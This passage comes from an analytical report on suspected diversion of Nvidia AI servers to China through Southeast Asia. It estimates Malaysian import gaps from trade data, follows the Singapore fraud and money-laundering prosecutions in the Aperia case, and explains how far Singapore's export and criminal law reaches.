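|---|---|---|
| As above | 378,000 | 530 MW |
| $25,000 per chip | 453,000 | 630 MW |
| $37,500 per chip | 302,000 | 420 MW |
| 2 kilowatts per chip | 378,000 | 760 MW |
| Only half the value is AI hardware | 189,000 | 260 MW |
| Half the value, and $37,500 per chip | 151,000 | 210 MW |
| $25,000 and 2 kilowatts per chip | 453,000 | 910 MW |

The first assumption matters most and has the least evidence. The highest row is also unlikely, because the chips that use 2 kilowatts are the expensive ones.

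The estimate of how much capacity Malaysia opened over the sixteen months is rougher. If Malaysia had 200 MW at the start of 2022 and opened the other 1,200 MW at a steady pace up to November 2026, it added about 20 MW a month, or 330 MW over the sixteen months. Construction probably sped up over time, so the true figure is probably lower, perhaps 200 MW.

On the central figures, the AI hardware Malaysia imported needed 200 MW more than the 330 MW of new capacity. That gap is equivalent to about 143,000 chips, worth $4.3 billion. Some of the new capacity certainly went to ordinary cloud servers, which would widen the gap. But the calculation can't establish that there was a gap, because if only half of the imports were AI hardware, that hardware would have needed 260 MW and fitted within the new capacity.

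The $2.74 billion of imports in April 2025 alone would buy about 91,000 chips needing 128 MW, six times the assumed monthly addition to capacity. At that pace, Malaysia would have filled its entire 2026 capacity in eleven months. Nobody was installing servers in Malaysia that fast, so much of what arrived that month must have been stored, installed in data halls that were already open, or sent out of the country.

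### Why a gap would not prove diversion

Chips often leave Malaysia legitimately, because the country assembles servers for export. TrendForce (2025) reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn had been assembling server racks in Johor since 2023, and that the American company Super Micro's new capacity there began shipping at the end of 2024, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month. If every rack held four eight-chip servers, 5,000 racks would use 160,000 chips, far more than Malaysia imported in its record month. Actual output was surely lower and many racks hold no AI chips, but assembly on this scale could account for the whole apparent surplus. Malaysia's exports of what its trade agency calls AI-enabling products reached RM319 billion in early 2026, up 42.9%, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia’s trade surges amid AI boom*. That was more than half of all its exports, so the category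 must be very broad.

Timing could also produce a gap, because buyers who fear new US rules will stockpile and servers often arrive months before a data hall has power. If the servers imported by April 2025 went into space that opened between mid-2024 and late 2025, and construction had reached 30 MW a month by then, the available capacity rises from 330 MW to 480 MW and the central gap nearly closes.

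The absence of a gap wouldn't rule out diversion either. Operators count capacity when a hall is ready, even if it is empty, so national totals could match while a few hundred servers went to Shenzhen. Taiwan's figures also omit any server that reached Malaysia from the United States or Mexico. The comparison can show that a country is importing more servers than it can use, but it can't identify which servers, if any, were diverted.

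### Servers that China recorded and Malaysia did not

Each shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' trade records, as an export in one and an import in the other. Juniewicz compared the Malaysian and Chinese records for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

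This $3.2 billion discrepancy is the strongest statistical evidence of diversion through Malaysia, because smugglers have to mislead customs when they export the chips but have little to hide when they import them into China. As Epoch AI notes, selling chips under US export controls isn't illegal there. At $30,000 each, $3.2 billion would be about 107,000 chips, just under a quarter of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled to China by all routes in those two years.

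Malaysian customs has found shipments that would produce this kind of discrepancy. In June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 server units worth RM52.9 million that were labelled "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a later shipment whose paperwork listed the servers as electric components. But both shipments came after the period Juniewicz studied, and together they are worth less than 1% of the discrepancy.

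The discrepancy can also have innocent explanations. Import statistics usually record where goods were made, and export statistics where they were sent. If a factory in Johor sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The server may also contain no controlled chip. Ordinary servers are legal to sell to China, and servers with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, were legal to sell there until April 2025. The two countries may also classify the same servers under different codes, as the United States and Taiwan do. Adding the three codes together removes any discrepancy this causes, so whatever remains needs another explanation.

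### Thailand

Thailand's headline trade figures give growth rates for computer imports but not their value, and the rates swing widely. Imports of computers and components fell by 11.1% in the year to December 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Thailand Import Growth at Over 3-Year High* (2026). By June 2026 computer imports were up 52.8% (Trading Economics, *Thailand Import Growth at 5-Year High*). Total imports were $344.9 billion in 2025, $228.5 billion in the first half of 2026 and $38.4 billion in July. KResearch (2026), a Thai bank's research arm, attributed April's 45% jump in total imports to energy prices as well as investment in AI and data centres.

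Servers in Thailand could be used in data centres or in manufacturing, and both uses are growing. The government approved 36 data-centre projects in 2025, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-Up*. Thailand NOW's *IMF ranks Thailand among elite exporters for AI hardware* quotes an industry leader who says many factories making servers, storage devices and parts are at or near full capacity. It also reports that electronics imports more than doubled in the first five months of 2026. The United States bought $21 billion of computers from Thailand in 2025, up from $6.1 billion in 2020, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a lobby group that favours tariffs.

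Factories that import boards and export finished machines could explain most of what these figures show. But Thailand has made hard drives for decades, and heading 8471 covers those too. The Malaysian calculation cannot be repeated without a value for server imports or a figure for the capacity that opened, so the statistics neither support nor weaken a suspicion of diversion.

### Vietnam

Exporters have needed a US licence to send controlled chips to Vietnam since November 2023, a requirement that didn't apply to Malaysia. A jump in Vietnam's imports of controlled servers would therefore have been more suspicious than Malaysia's. The published import figures can't show whether there was one, because Vietnam's customs office reports computers, electronic goods and components as a single line worth more than $100 billion a year.

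Vietnam's export figures are clearer. Exports under the Federal Reserve's three codes rose from 3.8% of Vietnam's GDP in the first quarter of 2022 to 9.6% in the second quarter of 2025, when nearly three-quarters of them went to countries other than the United States. American purchases of Vietnamese computers, including laptops, rose from $2.1 billion in 2020 to $34.4 billion in 2025, according to the same lobby group. De Soyres and colleagues count Vietnam among the economies that AI demand has turned into large exporters, and one would expect a country that assembles computers for others to have record imports from Taiwan.

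The evidence of diversion comes from individual shipments instead. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Shipments of that size are too small to show up in national statistics, and Vietnam could have passed on hundreds of them without changing any of the figures above.

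## The Singapore prosecutions over servers sent to Malaysia

Singapore prosecutors have charged five people and six companies over servers sold to Singapore firms. At least some of the servers went on to Malaysia. Prosecutors allege that the buyers lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the machines, and that several of the accused took some of the proceeds. By mid-November 2026 no court had convicted anyone. The main charges are fraud and money laundering, so prosecutors could probably win the case without showing that any chips reached China.

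### The tip, the raids and the first three accused

Singapore's police and customs service opened the investigation in February 2025, after an anonymous informant claimed that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and perhaps further. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said on 3 March that the tip had not come from any country or sovereign entity, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) makes the same point. The investigation had looked like a response to American pressure because US officials were asking about DeepSeek's chips at the time, and their interest may still have affected how fast the police moved.

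Officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*, an online encyclopedia entry that takes these numbers from a local news site. Police have also given 22 as the number of individuals and companies under investigation, so one of the two counts may have been mistaken for the other.

On 27 February 2025 prosecutors charged three of the people arrested. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, Singaporeans who worked for a group of technology companies called Aperia, each faced one count of conspiracy to commit fraud. Li Ming, a Chinese national, faced one count of fraud. The Edge Singapore reported that Li was accused of claiming that a company named Luxuriate Your Life "would be the end-user of the items", and that police had not named the products or the supplier.

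Four days later, Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro, two American server makers, had supplied servers to Singapore-based companies, which had exported them to Malaysia. He said the servers likely contained items subject to US export controls, and that Singapore had asked the American and Malaysian authorities for information.

Prosecutors brought more charges on 6 March (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). They amended the first charge against Wei and Woon to name Dell as the supplier, and added a second accusing them of assuring Super Micro that the goods would go only to the authorised recipients. Li's second charge, under the Computer Misuse Act, concerned access to an account at the Singapore bank OCBC that he had allegedly used to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life.

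Most of that hearing was about whether the men should stay in custody. Investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, were requesting bank statements and wanted help from police forces abroad. Li's lawyer, Wendell Wong, objected that none of this required his client to be in custody, and pointed out that nobody had called Li a flight risk. The prosecutor replied that Li might collude with others or contaminate evidence, because investigators had found a close association between Li, his spouse and a nominee shareholder (someone who holds shares for another person) of a company involved in the case. The judge kept all three men in custody for another eight days.

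The remark about the nominee may matter because the US headquarters test depends on who is really behind a company. But the prosecutor did not say for whom the nominee held the shares.

### The US$390 million

At the next hearing, on 13 March, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*. Reuters did not break the total down between Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life or say how many servers it covered.

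At roughly US$300,000 for an eight-chip server, US$390 million would buy about 1,300 servers with 10,400 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure used in the estimate for Malaysia's imports, they would need about 15 MW. Malaysia was opening about 20 MW of data-centre capacity a month and could have housed all of them, so the size of the case is not evidence that the servers left the country.

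The purchases also might not appear in Nvidia's Singapore revenue, which counts only sales to its direct customers, such as Dell. If the minister's figure of under 1% for physical deliveries covered only those sales, it might not include the purchases either.

### Jenny Lim and the July charges

Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, on 2 April 2026. She was the chief financial officer of Aperia International, one of the group's companies. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), she conspired with Wei and Woon from November 2023 to February 2025 to falsely tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers.

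The starting date may be significant because the headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023. The test gave any Chinese customer that had been buying openly through a Singapore subsidiary a new reason to put another company's name on the order. However, prosecutors have not publicly identified any Chinese customer of Aperia as the intended user, and resellers can have other reasons to pose as end users, such as getting a discount that the supplier doesn't offer to resellers.

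The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) added a third supplier to the case, the Taiwanese company Asus, and announced the first charges against companies. Woon, Lim, Li and Luxuriate Your Life faced new charges on 1 July, and Wei and the three Aperia companies followed on 6 July.

Wei, Woon and Lim now face eight fraud counts each. The companies also face eight between them: five against Aperia International, two against Aperia Cloud Services (II) and one against A-Speed Infotech, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). The matching totals suggest that the 32 counts cover eight alleged deceptions, and that prosecutors charged all three officers and one company over each.

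The new money-laundering charges give the first indication of who allegedly profited:

- Wei allegedly used about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million, which he bought between July and October 2024. It is a Good Class Bungalow, Singapore's planning category for its largest detached homes.
- He also received about S$5.8 million in his personal bank accounts, of which prosecutors attribute S$3.2 million to crime.
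- Woon and Lim each received about S$1.2 million, of which prosecutors attribute about S$1 million to crime.

If these sums don't overlap, the alleged proceeds total about S$43 million, or US$33 million. That is between 8% and 9% of the US$390 million, a plausible reseller's margin, though prosecutors have not described it as one.

Police valued the assets they had seized or blocked at more than S$56 million. Nearly all of that is the house, which they have barred anyone from selling or transferring but have not seized. Their order covers the whole property, including the roughly S$17 million that prosecutors don't trace to crime. They seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

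The allegations against Li also changed. In February 2025 he was accused of falsely saying that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user of the servers. By July 2026 police were alleging that he had made two false statements to Super Micro in November 2023: that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other firms, and that he was its employee. Investigators believe he controlled it. If the newer account is complete, Super Micro knew that other firms would use the servers, and the question is whether Luxuriate Your Life ever meant to keep and lease them.

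Li is also charged with knowingly taking part in running the company for a fraudulent purpose. Two lesser charges involve other companies, which police did not name. Li allegedly helped someone gain unauthorised access to one company's bank account and abetted a company director's failure to exercise reasonable diligence.

### Shi Bingzhe and the 917 servers

The charges up to July mostly concerned what buyers had told suppliers. On 13 November 2026, prosecutors turned to companies that had allegedly received the goods. They charged Shi Bingzhe, a 34-year-old Chinese national, with 41 offences (The Star, *Singapore court hands Chinese national 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips*, 2026). Shi was the director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, both Singapore companies.

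The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports six counts against Superphi and 35 against NJ Global, which add up to the 41 against Shi.

Reports differ on what Shi is accused of. AsiaOne wrote at one point that he had consented to fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) said he was charged with consenting to money laundering by the two companies. CNA's version fits the maximum sentence of ten years per count, since fraud carries up to twenty. Nobody has publicly accused Shi of lying to a supplier. Prosecutors treat the servers themselves as the criminal benefit. They allege that Aperia International obtained the servers by fraud and that the two companies had reasonable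 grounds to believe this when they took them over.

The transactions averaged about 22 servers each. If all 917 were eight-chip AI servers at US$300,000 each, they held 7,336 chips and were worth about US$275 million, or 70% of the US$390 million. The two figures could therefore cover largely the same goods, but prosecutors have not said how they relate. The US$390 million figure is also twenty months older and predates the charges involving Asus.

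The value matters for sentencing because each company could be fined up to S$1 million or twice the value of the benefit, whichever is greater, on every count. At the assumed price, the maximum fines would total about US$550 million, which may be far more than either company could pay.

### The alleged scheme, step by step

The police statements and the minister's account suggest the following sequence for the Aperia servers.

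1. An Aperia officer approaches Dell, Super Micro or Asus to buy servers.
2. The supplier needs to know who will use the machines. The officer names one of the Aperia companies as the end user.
3. The supplier accepts this and sends the servers to Singapore.
4. Aperia International passes servers to Superphi or NJ Global, a few dozen or fewer at a time on average.
5. Somebody exports servers to Malaysia.
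6. The servers either stay there or continue to another country.

Prosecutors have brought charges over the false statements in step 2 and the transfers in step 4. The account of step 5 comes from Shanmugam and from preliminary investigations. The accounts of the November charges don't trace the 917 servers to Malaysia, and the servers that went there could have been different ones. It is also unclear what happened to any servers bought between November 2023, when the alleged false statements began, and May 2024, when the transfers to Shi's companies began.

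Luxuriate Your Life was a separate buyer, and Li allegedly approached Super Micro on its behalf. Police have not said who ended up with its servers. Investigators have handled the two sets of purchases as one case, but prosecutors have not publicly alleged that Li conspired with the Aperia officers.

The table shows where the cases stood in mid-November 2026.

| Accused | Charges | Alleged period | Plea or status |
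|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aperia chief executive | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | November 2023 to February 2025 (fraud) | Pleaded not guilty on 6 July 2026 |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie, Aperia head of sales | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | November 2023 to February 2025 (fraud) | Had not indicated a plea by 6 July 2026 |
| Jenny Lim, Aperia chief financial officer | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | November 2023 to February 2025 (fraud) | Had not indicated a plea by 6 July 2026 |
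| Li Ming, alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 1 of computer misuse, 1 of abetting a director's breach of duty | November 2023 (fraud) | Had not indicated a plea by 6 July 2026 |
| Shi Bingzhe, officer of Superphi and NJ Global | 41 of consenting to money laundering | May 2024 to February 2025 | Next hearing 4 January 2027 |
| Aperia International | 5 of fraud | November 2023 to February 2025 | Contests the charges |
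| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 of fraud | November 2023 to February 2025 | Contests the charges |
| A-Speed Infotech | 1 of fraud | November 2023 to February 2025 | Contests the charge |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud | November 2023 | No plea reported |
| Superphi | 6 of money laundering | May 2024 to February 2025 | Next hearing 4 January 2027 |
| NJ Global Financial | 35 of money laundering | May 2024 to February 2025 | Next hearing 4 January 2027 |

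Each fraud count against the Aperia companies may cover a shorter period than the table suggests, because police gave one date range for the whole conspiracy. The court set pre-trial conferences for Wei and the three Aperia companies on 14 August 2026. No trial date was public by mid-November.

### What the accused say

Only Wei and the Aperia companies have publicly responded to the charges. Gao reports in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case* that Wei's lawyer called them "misconceived". Aperia denied the allegations and said it was unfortunate that the companies faced them "despite their best efforts". Wei's lawyers also said that he was out on bail, which the court had raised that day to more than S$1.2 million.

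His lawyers gave Alkhatib a slightly fuller version, saying the charges concern commercial transactions with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere, which had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. They want the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account.

The US introduced the headquarters test in the month the alleged conspiracy began and published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, just before the conspiracy allegedly ended. These changes could easily have left a company unsure whether a given customer needed a licence, but they don't explain why an officer would name Aperia as the end user if the servers were for somebody else. To use the rule changes against the fraud counts, the defence probably has to connect them to what the officers thought they were declaring.

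The defence might do better to dispute the meaning of "end user". If a cloud company buys a server, keeps it and rents out its computing power, the company operates the machine while its customers run their software on it, and either could reasonably claim to be the user. An Aperia company with that business model might have described itself as the end user in good faith. Wei's lawyers have not publicly made this argument, and it would be hard to apply to the 917 servers if Aperia International really handed them over to other firms. Its strength would depend largely on the wording of the suppliers' forms and on whether the transfers were sales or leases.

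### Which chips, where they went and whether US law applied

Police have not named a chip model in their statements about the charges. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the servers likely contained controlled items. Sixteen months later, *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) still described them as "possibly embedded with Nvidia AI chips". Dell and Super Micro also sell ordinary servers, so buying from them doesn't show that the servers contained controlled chips. The alleged profits fit expensive AI hardware better than office equipment, but they are weak evidence about any particular machine.

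In November 2026, Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the purchase, reported that Aperia Cloud Services had bought Dell servers containing H800s. Chinese government filings later linked the same servers to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Longteng's founder, Alice Huang, had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company also under police investigation.

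This is the closest public evidence comes to connecting an Aperia purchase with China. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, and a Singapore buyer could have ordered the H100, which has faster links between chips. An order for H800s might point to a Chinese customer, or just to leftover stock that Nvidia could no longer sell in China.

Bloomberg did not establish how Longteng got the servers, and the EconoTimes summary gives no purchase date. The date matters because exporters could lawfully send H800s to China before the autumn of 2023. It is also unclear whether the criminal case covers these machines. Prosecutors charged Aperia Cloud Services (II), and Bloomberg may have meant a separate company with almost the same name.

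Shanmugam said in March 2025 that "we do not know for certain at this point" where the servers went after Malaysia, according to Wiki.sg. Investigators may have found out since then, but police have not announced a destination.

Without knowing the chip model and the final user, nobody can tell from public information whether a particular shipment needed a US licence. Prosecutors have not alleged that the accused broke US rules, and they have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing.

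Suppliers' order forms, serial numbers and repair requests could help identify the chips and trace the machines, but some of those records are outside Singapore's reach. In November 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reported that Singapore had sought information about Super Micro the year before and had received only limited help. That request was part of the Megaspeed investigation, but the same difficulty could affect the Aperia case, because Super Micro is one of the three suppliers that Wei and his colleagues allegedly deceived.

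## Why Singapore charged fraud: what its export and criminal law can reach

Sending an AI server from Singapore to Malaysia in breach of US export rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore. Singapore enforces United Nations sanctions and its own list of controlled goods, but not export rules that other countries impose unilaterally. Prosecutors in the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life cases therefore brought fraud charges over what the buyers had allegedly told their suppliers.

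Ministers have described this policy consistently since the DeepSeek inquiries. Tan See Leng told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore currently had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. Vivian Balakrishnan argued in the same debate that any of the world's 200 countries could issue such controls, and that Singapore couldn't be obliged to enforce them all. When a member of parliament asked about a US indictment in April 2026, K. Shanmugam replied that "Singapore will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026)).

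All three also warned companies against using Singapore to get around foreign controls. Balakrishnan promised action against "evasion, deception, false declarations", according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Singapore has offences for deception and false declarations, but none for openly evading another country's controls.

The UN sanctions give Singapore no basis for restricting exports to China. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (Feroz, 2025), a presentation for Singapore Customs, lists the countries restricted under Singapore's import and export regulations. The list includes Russia but not China. The Security Council has never sanctioned Russia, and Singapore imposed those restrictions itself after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Singapore can therefore restrict exports without a UN mandate, and its lack of a similar rule for AI chips going to China is a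 policy choice.

### The Strategic Goods (Control) Act

The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) is the export law that comes closest to covering the servers. Section 5 bans the export of "strategic goods" without a permit. Prosecutors must show that the item was on the government's list, that the accused exported it and that no permit covered it. The section contains no reference to foreign export rules.

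The list follows four agreements among exporting countries: the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. For dual-use goods, Singapore copies the European Union's list. That list has no entry specifically for AI chips, but its entry for powerful computers, 4A003, could cover some AI servers.

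US chip rules give full credit for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI. Entry 4A003 counts 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation, and covers computers that score above 70 weighted teraflops. The score is the number of 64-bit operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by 0.3 or 0.9 depending on the type of processor. At the lower weighting:

- Eight H100s score about 82 (8 × 34 × 0.3), above the threshold.
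- Eight H800s score about 2 (8 × 1 × 0.3), because Nvidia cut that chip's 64-bit performance drastically.

An H100 server therefore probably needs a Singapore permit to go to Malaysia, while an H800 server probably doesn't under this entry. The calculation is rough because the entry has its own rules about which processors count together, and the manufacturer's official classification would be better evidence. Malaysia added a separate AI-chip category to its own rules in July 2025. It seems to have expected some overlap between that category and its version of 4A003, since the directive from its trade ministry, MITI (2025), has a line for goods already specified there.

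Singapore Customs can grant a permit to export even a listed server to a data centre in Johor. None of the published charges were brought under this Act. That may be because the servers were below the threshold, the exporter held permits, or investigators lack evidence about who exported what.

Whether a shipment needs a permit also depends on its route. A server delivered to a Singapore company and later sent to Johor counts as an export. Goods count as transhipped only if they travel between two foreign countries on a single set of transport papers, with no recipient in Singapore. Feroz explains that less sensitive listed items being transhipped need a permit only if they stay in a free trade zone for more than 21 days after arriving by air, or 45 days after arriving by sea. Similar exemptions apply to goods in transit.

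A server flown from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur is outside these rules even if a Singapore trader ordered and paid for it. The Act has a brokering offence for deals moving goods between two foreign countries, but it covers only certain weapons, ammunition and explosives, plus anything linked to weapons of mass destruction. If Tan's figures are right, nearly all the goods Nvidia billed to Singapore never entered the country, so the Act applied to very few of them.

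The Act also has a catch-all for unlisted goods. It applies if the exporter knows, has reasonable grounds to suspect, or has been told by a customs officer that the goods are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. It would cover a server meant for simulating nuclear warheads, but not one meant for training a chatbot or for ordinary military work such as analysing drone footage. An exporter accused only of having reasonable grounds to suspect has a defence if it made all reasonable inquiries and was satisfied with the answers.

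A first offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. For twenty servers worth US$6 million, the fine could reach US$18 million. Repeat offenders face up to three years in prison and a fine of up to four times the value of the goods.

### Customs declarations

Traders must also describe their goods truthfully. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* lists false declarations in permit applications as a common offence, and gives the example of a freight forwarder that declared military electronic connectors as ordinary ones. A court fined the company for exporting them without a strategic goods permit.

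An exporter who labels an AI server "computer parts" to hide what it is could be prosecuted over the label, whether or not the shipment breaks US law. If the exporter correctly declares the model and its delivery to Johor, there is no false declaration to prosecute. Prosecutors in the server cases have not announced any charges over customs papers.

On 14 October 2025, Singapore Customs told traders to stop using generic descriptions and to give a clear description, brand, model, supplier and end use where applicable (*Advisory*, 2025). It also warned about misdeclarations made to evade export controls. These details make servers easier to find in the records and make it harder for a smuggler to avoid lying outright. But the listed details don't include the end user's name or parent company, which determine whether the US headquarters test applies.

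### The offences prosecutors used

The table compares the export offence with the three main offences in the server cases. The Singapore Police Force is the source for most of the penalties listed.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting listed goods without a permit | The item was listed, the accused exported it, and no permit covered it | 2 years, and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the goods' value (first conviction) |
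| Fraud by false representation, Penal Code section 424B | The accused made an untrue or misleading statement, knew that it was or might be, and acted fraudulently or dishonestly | 20 years and a fine |
| Fraudulent trading | A company did business for a fraudulent purpose, and the accused knowingly took part | 7 years or a S$15,000 fine, or both |
| Laundering criminal benefits | The property came at least partly from crime, and the accused acquired or converted it. If the crime was someone else's, the accused had reasonable grounds to believe this | 10 years and a S$500,000 fine |

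Section 424B took effect on 28 July 2023, less than four months before the first alleged lies. It covers fraud connected with contracts for goods and services, and the near-identical section 424A covers other fraud.

Prosecutors using section 424B do not have to prove that a victim was deceived, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023). This is the offence's main advantage for them. The ministry gave the example of the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, in which banks submitted false figures but it was hard to say who had relied on them. The older offence of cheating requires a deceived person who hands over property as a result, and carries up to ten years in prison, according to *Penal Code 1871 s 420* on Lawplayer, a legal website that reproduces Singapore statutes.

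Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B* shows that the false statement doesn't have to be material either. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that Dell would have refused the order if it had known the truth. They can also rely less on testimony from suppliers abroad, although they still need the statements themselves, perhaps from emails on the seized phones and computers.

Prosecutors must still prove intent. The first charge sheets accused Wei and Woon of "fraudulently making a false representation", according to The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips*. In the Penal Code, acting fraudulently means, roughly, intending to deceive someone and so gain an advantage or cause harm. This can apply even when the supplier was paid in full, because getting servers that the supplier would have withheld is an advantage, and a supplier misled about the end user risks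 penalties in the United States. The definition does not cover genuine business mistakes or contract disputes.

A promise about the future is harder to prosecute. The definition in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424A* includes statements about a person's state of mind, so a buyer who says "we will keep these servers" has lied if they are already planning to sell them, but not if they mean it and then accept a good offer six months later.

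Fraudulent trading targets how a company is run more than any one sale. Prosecutors have charged only Li with it, over Luxuriate Your Life. It could apply to a front company that existed to obtain servers by lying, wherever the servers went, but not to an honest reseller that ships to Malaysia, because prosecutors would have no fraudulent purpose to prove.

The laundering charges depend on an earlier crime. If a buyer obtained servers by fraud, the servers, the resale profit and a house bought with that profit can all count as benefits of crime. The earlier crime can also have been committed abroad, but generally only if the same conduct would be a serious crime in Singapore. A breach of a US licence rule alone is therefore unlikely to support a laundering charge.

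### The same sale with a lie and without one

Suppose a Singapore company orders twenty AI servers from an American manufacturer for US$6 million. It sells them for US$6.5 million to a second Singapore company, which obtains any Singapore permit it needs, declares the goods correctly and trucks them to Johor. A Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent runs them there. It is early 2024, so nobody needs a US licence.

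In one version, the first company falsely tells the manufacturer that it will use the servers itself, to get the better price offered to end users. The officer who signed the form could face up to 20 years in prison for making a false statement to gain an advantage. The US$500,000 profit may be criminal proceeds, and the second company may have committed money laundering if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the first had lied. These offences are all possible even though the shipment complied with US law.

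If the first company had instead named the Malaysian firm on the form, nobody would have committed an offence in Singapore, even though the same servers would have gone to the same data hall.

If the Malaysian firm is replaced by the Johor subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen, the exporter needs a US licence, and the manufacturer can see this from the honest form. A careful manufacturer would refuse the order. If it ships anyway, it has probably broken US law, but the Singapore buyer has not lied, and the sale is not a crime under the Singapore offences described above. With the false form, the manufacturer would not see the problem, and the buyer could face the same fraud charge as before.

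### What the fraud charge can and can't stop

Fraud law still gives the US controls a good deal of indirect support. A buyer acting for a banned customer usually has to lie, because an honest answer would stop a law-abiding supplier from shipping. Singapore can punish that lie more severely than it can punish an export without a permit, and it doesn't need to prove the chip model, the final destination or a breach of US law. It also avoids taking Washington's side, which matters because it wants to tell Beijing and Washington the same thing. The same offence would apply to a trader who lied to a Chinese supplier about where rare earths were going.

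A fraud charge works only when the buyer needs to deceive someone. If a salesman already knows who the real customer is, and the buyer knows that he knows, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the buyer intended to deceive him. Someone who buys used servers from an owner who asks no questions may never make a false statement. Fraud law also doesn't cover a buyer who was honest at the time of purchase and later changes its plans. Singapore would need a control on the export itself to reach these cases.

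The export law also limits what investigators can share abroad. Singapore Customs can demand information under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, but without consent it can give that information to a foreign investigator only for offences involving strategic goods or weapons-related items, and only if doing so is unlikely to harm Singapore's essential interests. Without consent, it could not share information gathered this way about an unlisted H800 server. Police have other channels for international help, so this doesn't rule out cooperation in a fraud case.

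Since the first arrests, Singapore's changes have mostly been guidance. On 4 April 2025 the trade ministry and Singapore Customs issued a *Joint Advisory* (2025), which encourages companies to screen customers and end users, watch for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, and take legal advice. *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025), by the US law firm WilmerHale, treats the advisory as part of a move towards tougher enforcement. The prosecutions are better evidence of that move than the advisory, which creates no new offence. The government issued another advisory on unilateral controls in June 2025, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore based firms*.

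A revised control list took effect on 1 December 2025. Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025) lists changes to the entries for electronics, sensors and aerospace, among others, but none in the category for computers. When the United States announced its licence requirement for Singapore in November 2026, Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, repeated the existing policy, saying the government would hold companies to account "if they violate Singapore's laws" (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026).

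## Megaspeed: a Singapore cloud company under investigation in three countries

Megaspeed International, a cloud company registered in Singapore, rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. US officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia are examining its shipments, and Indonesia's police chief says the FBI has asked for help there. By the end of November 2026, none of these countries had announced charges against the company. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export controls seriously.

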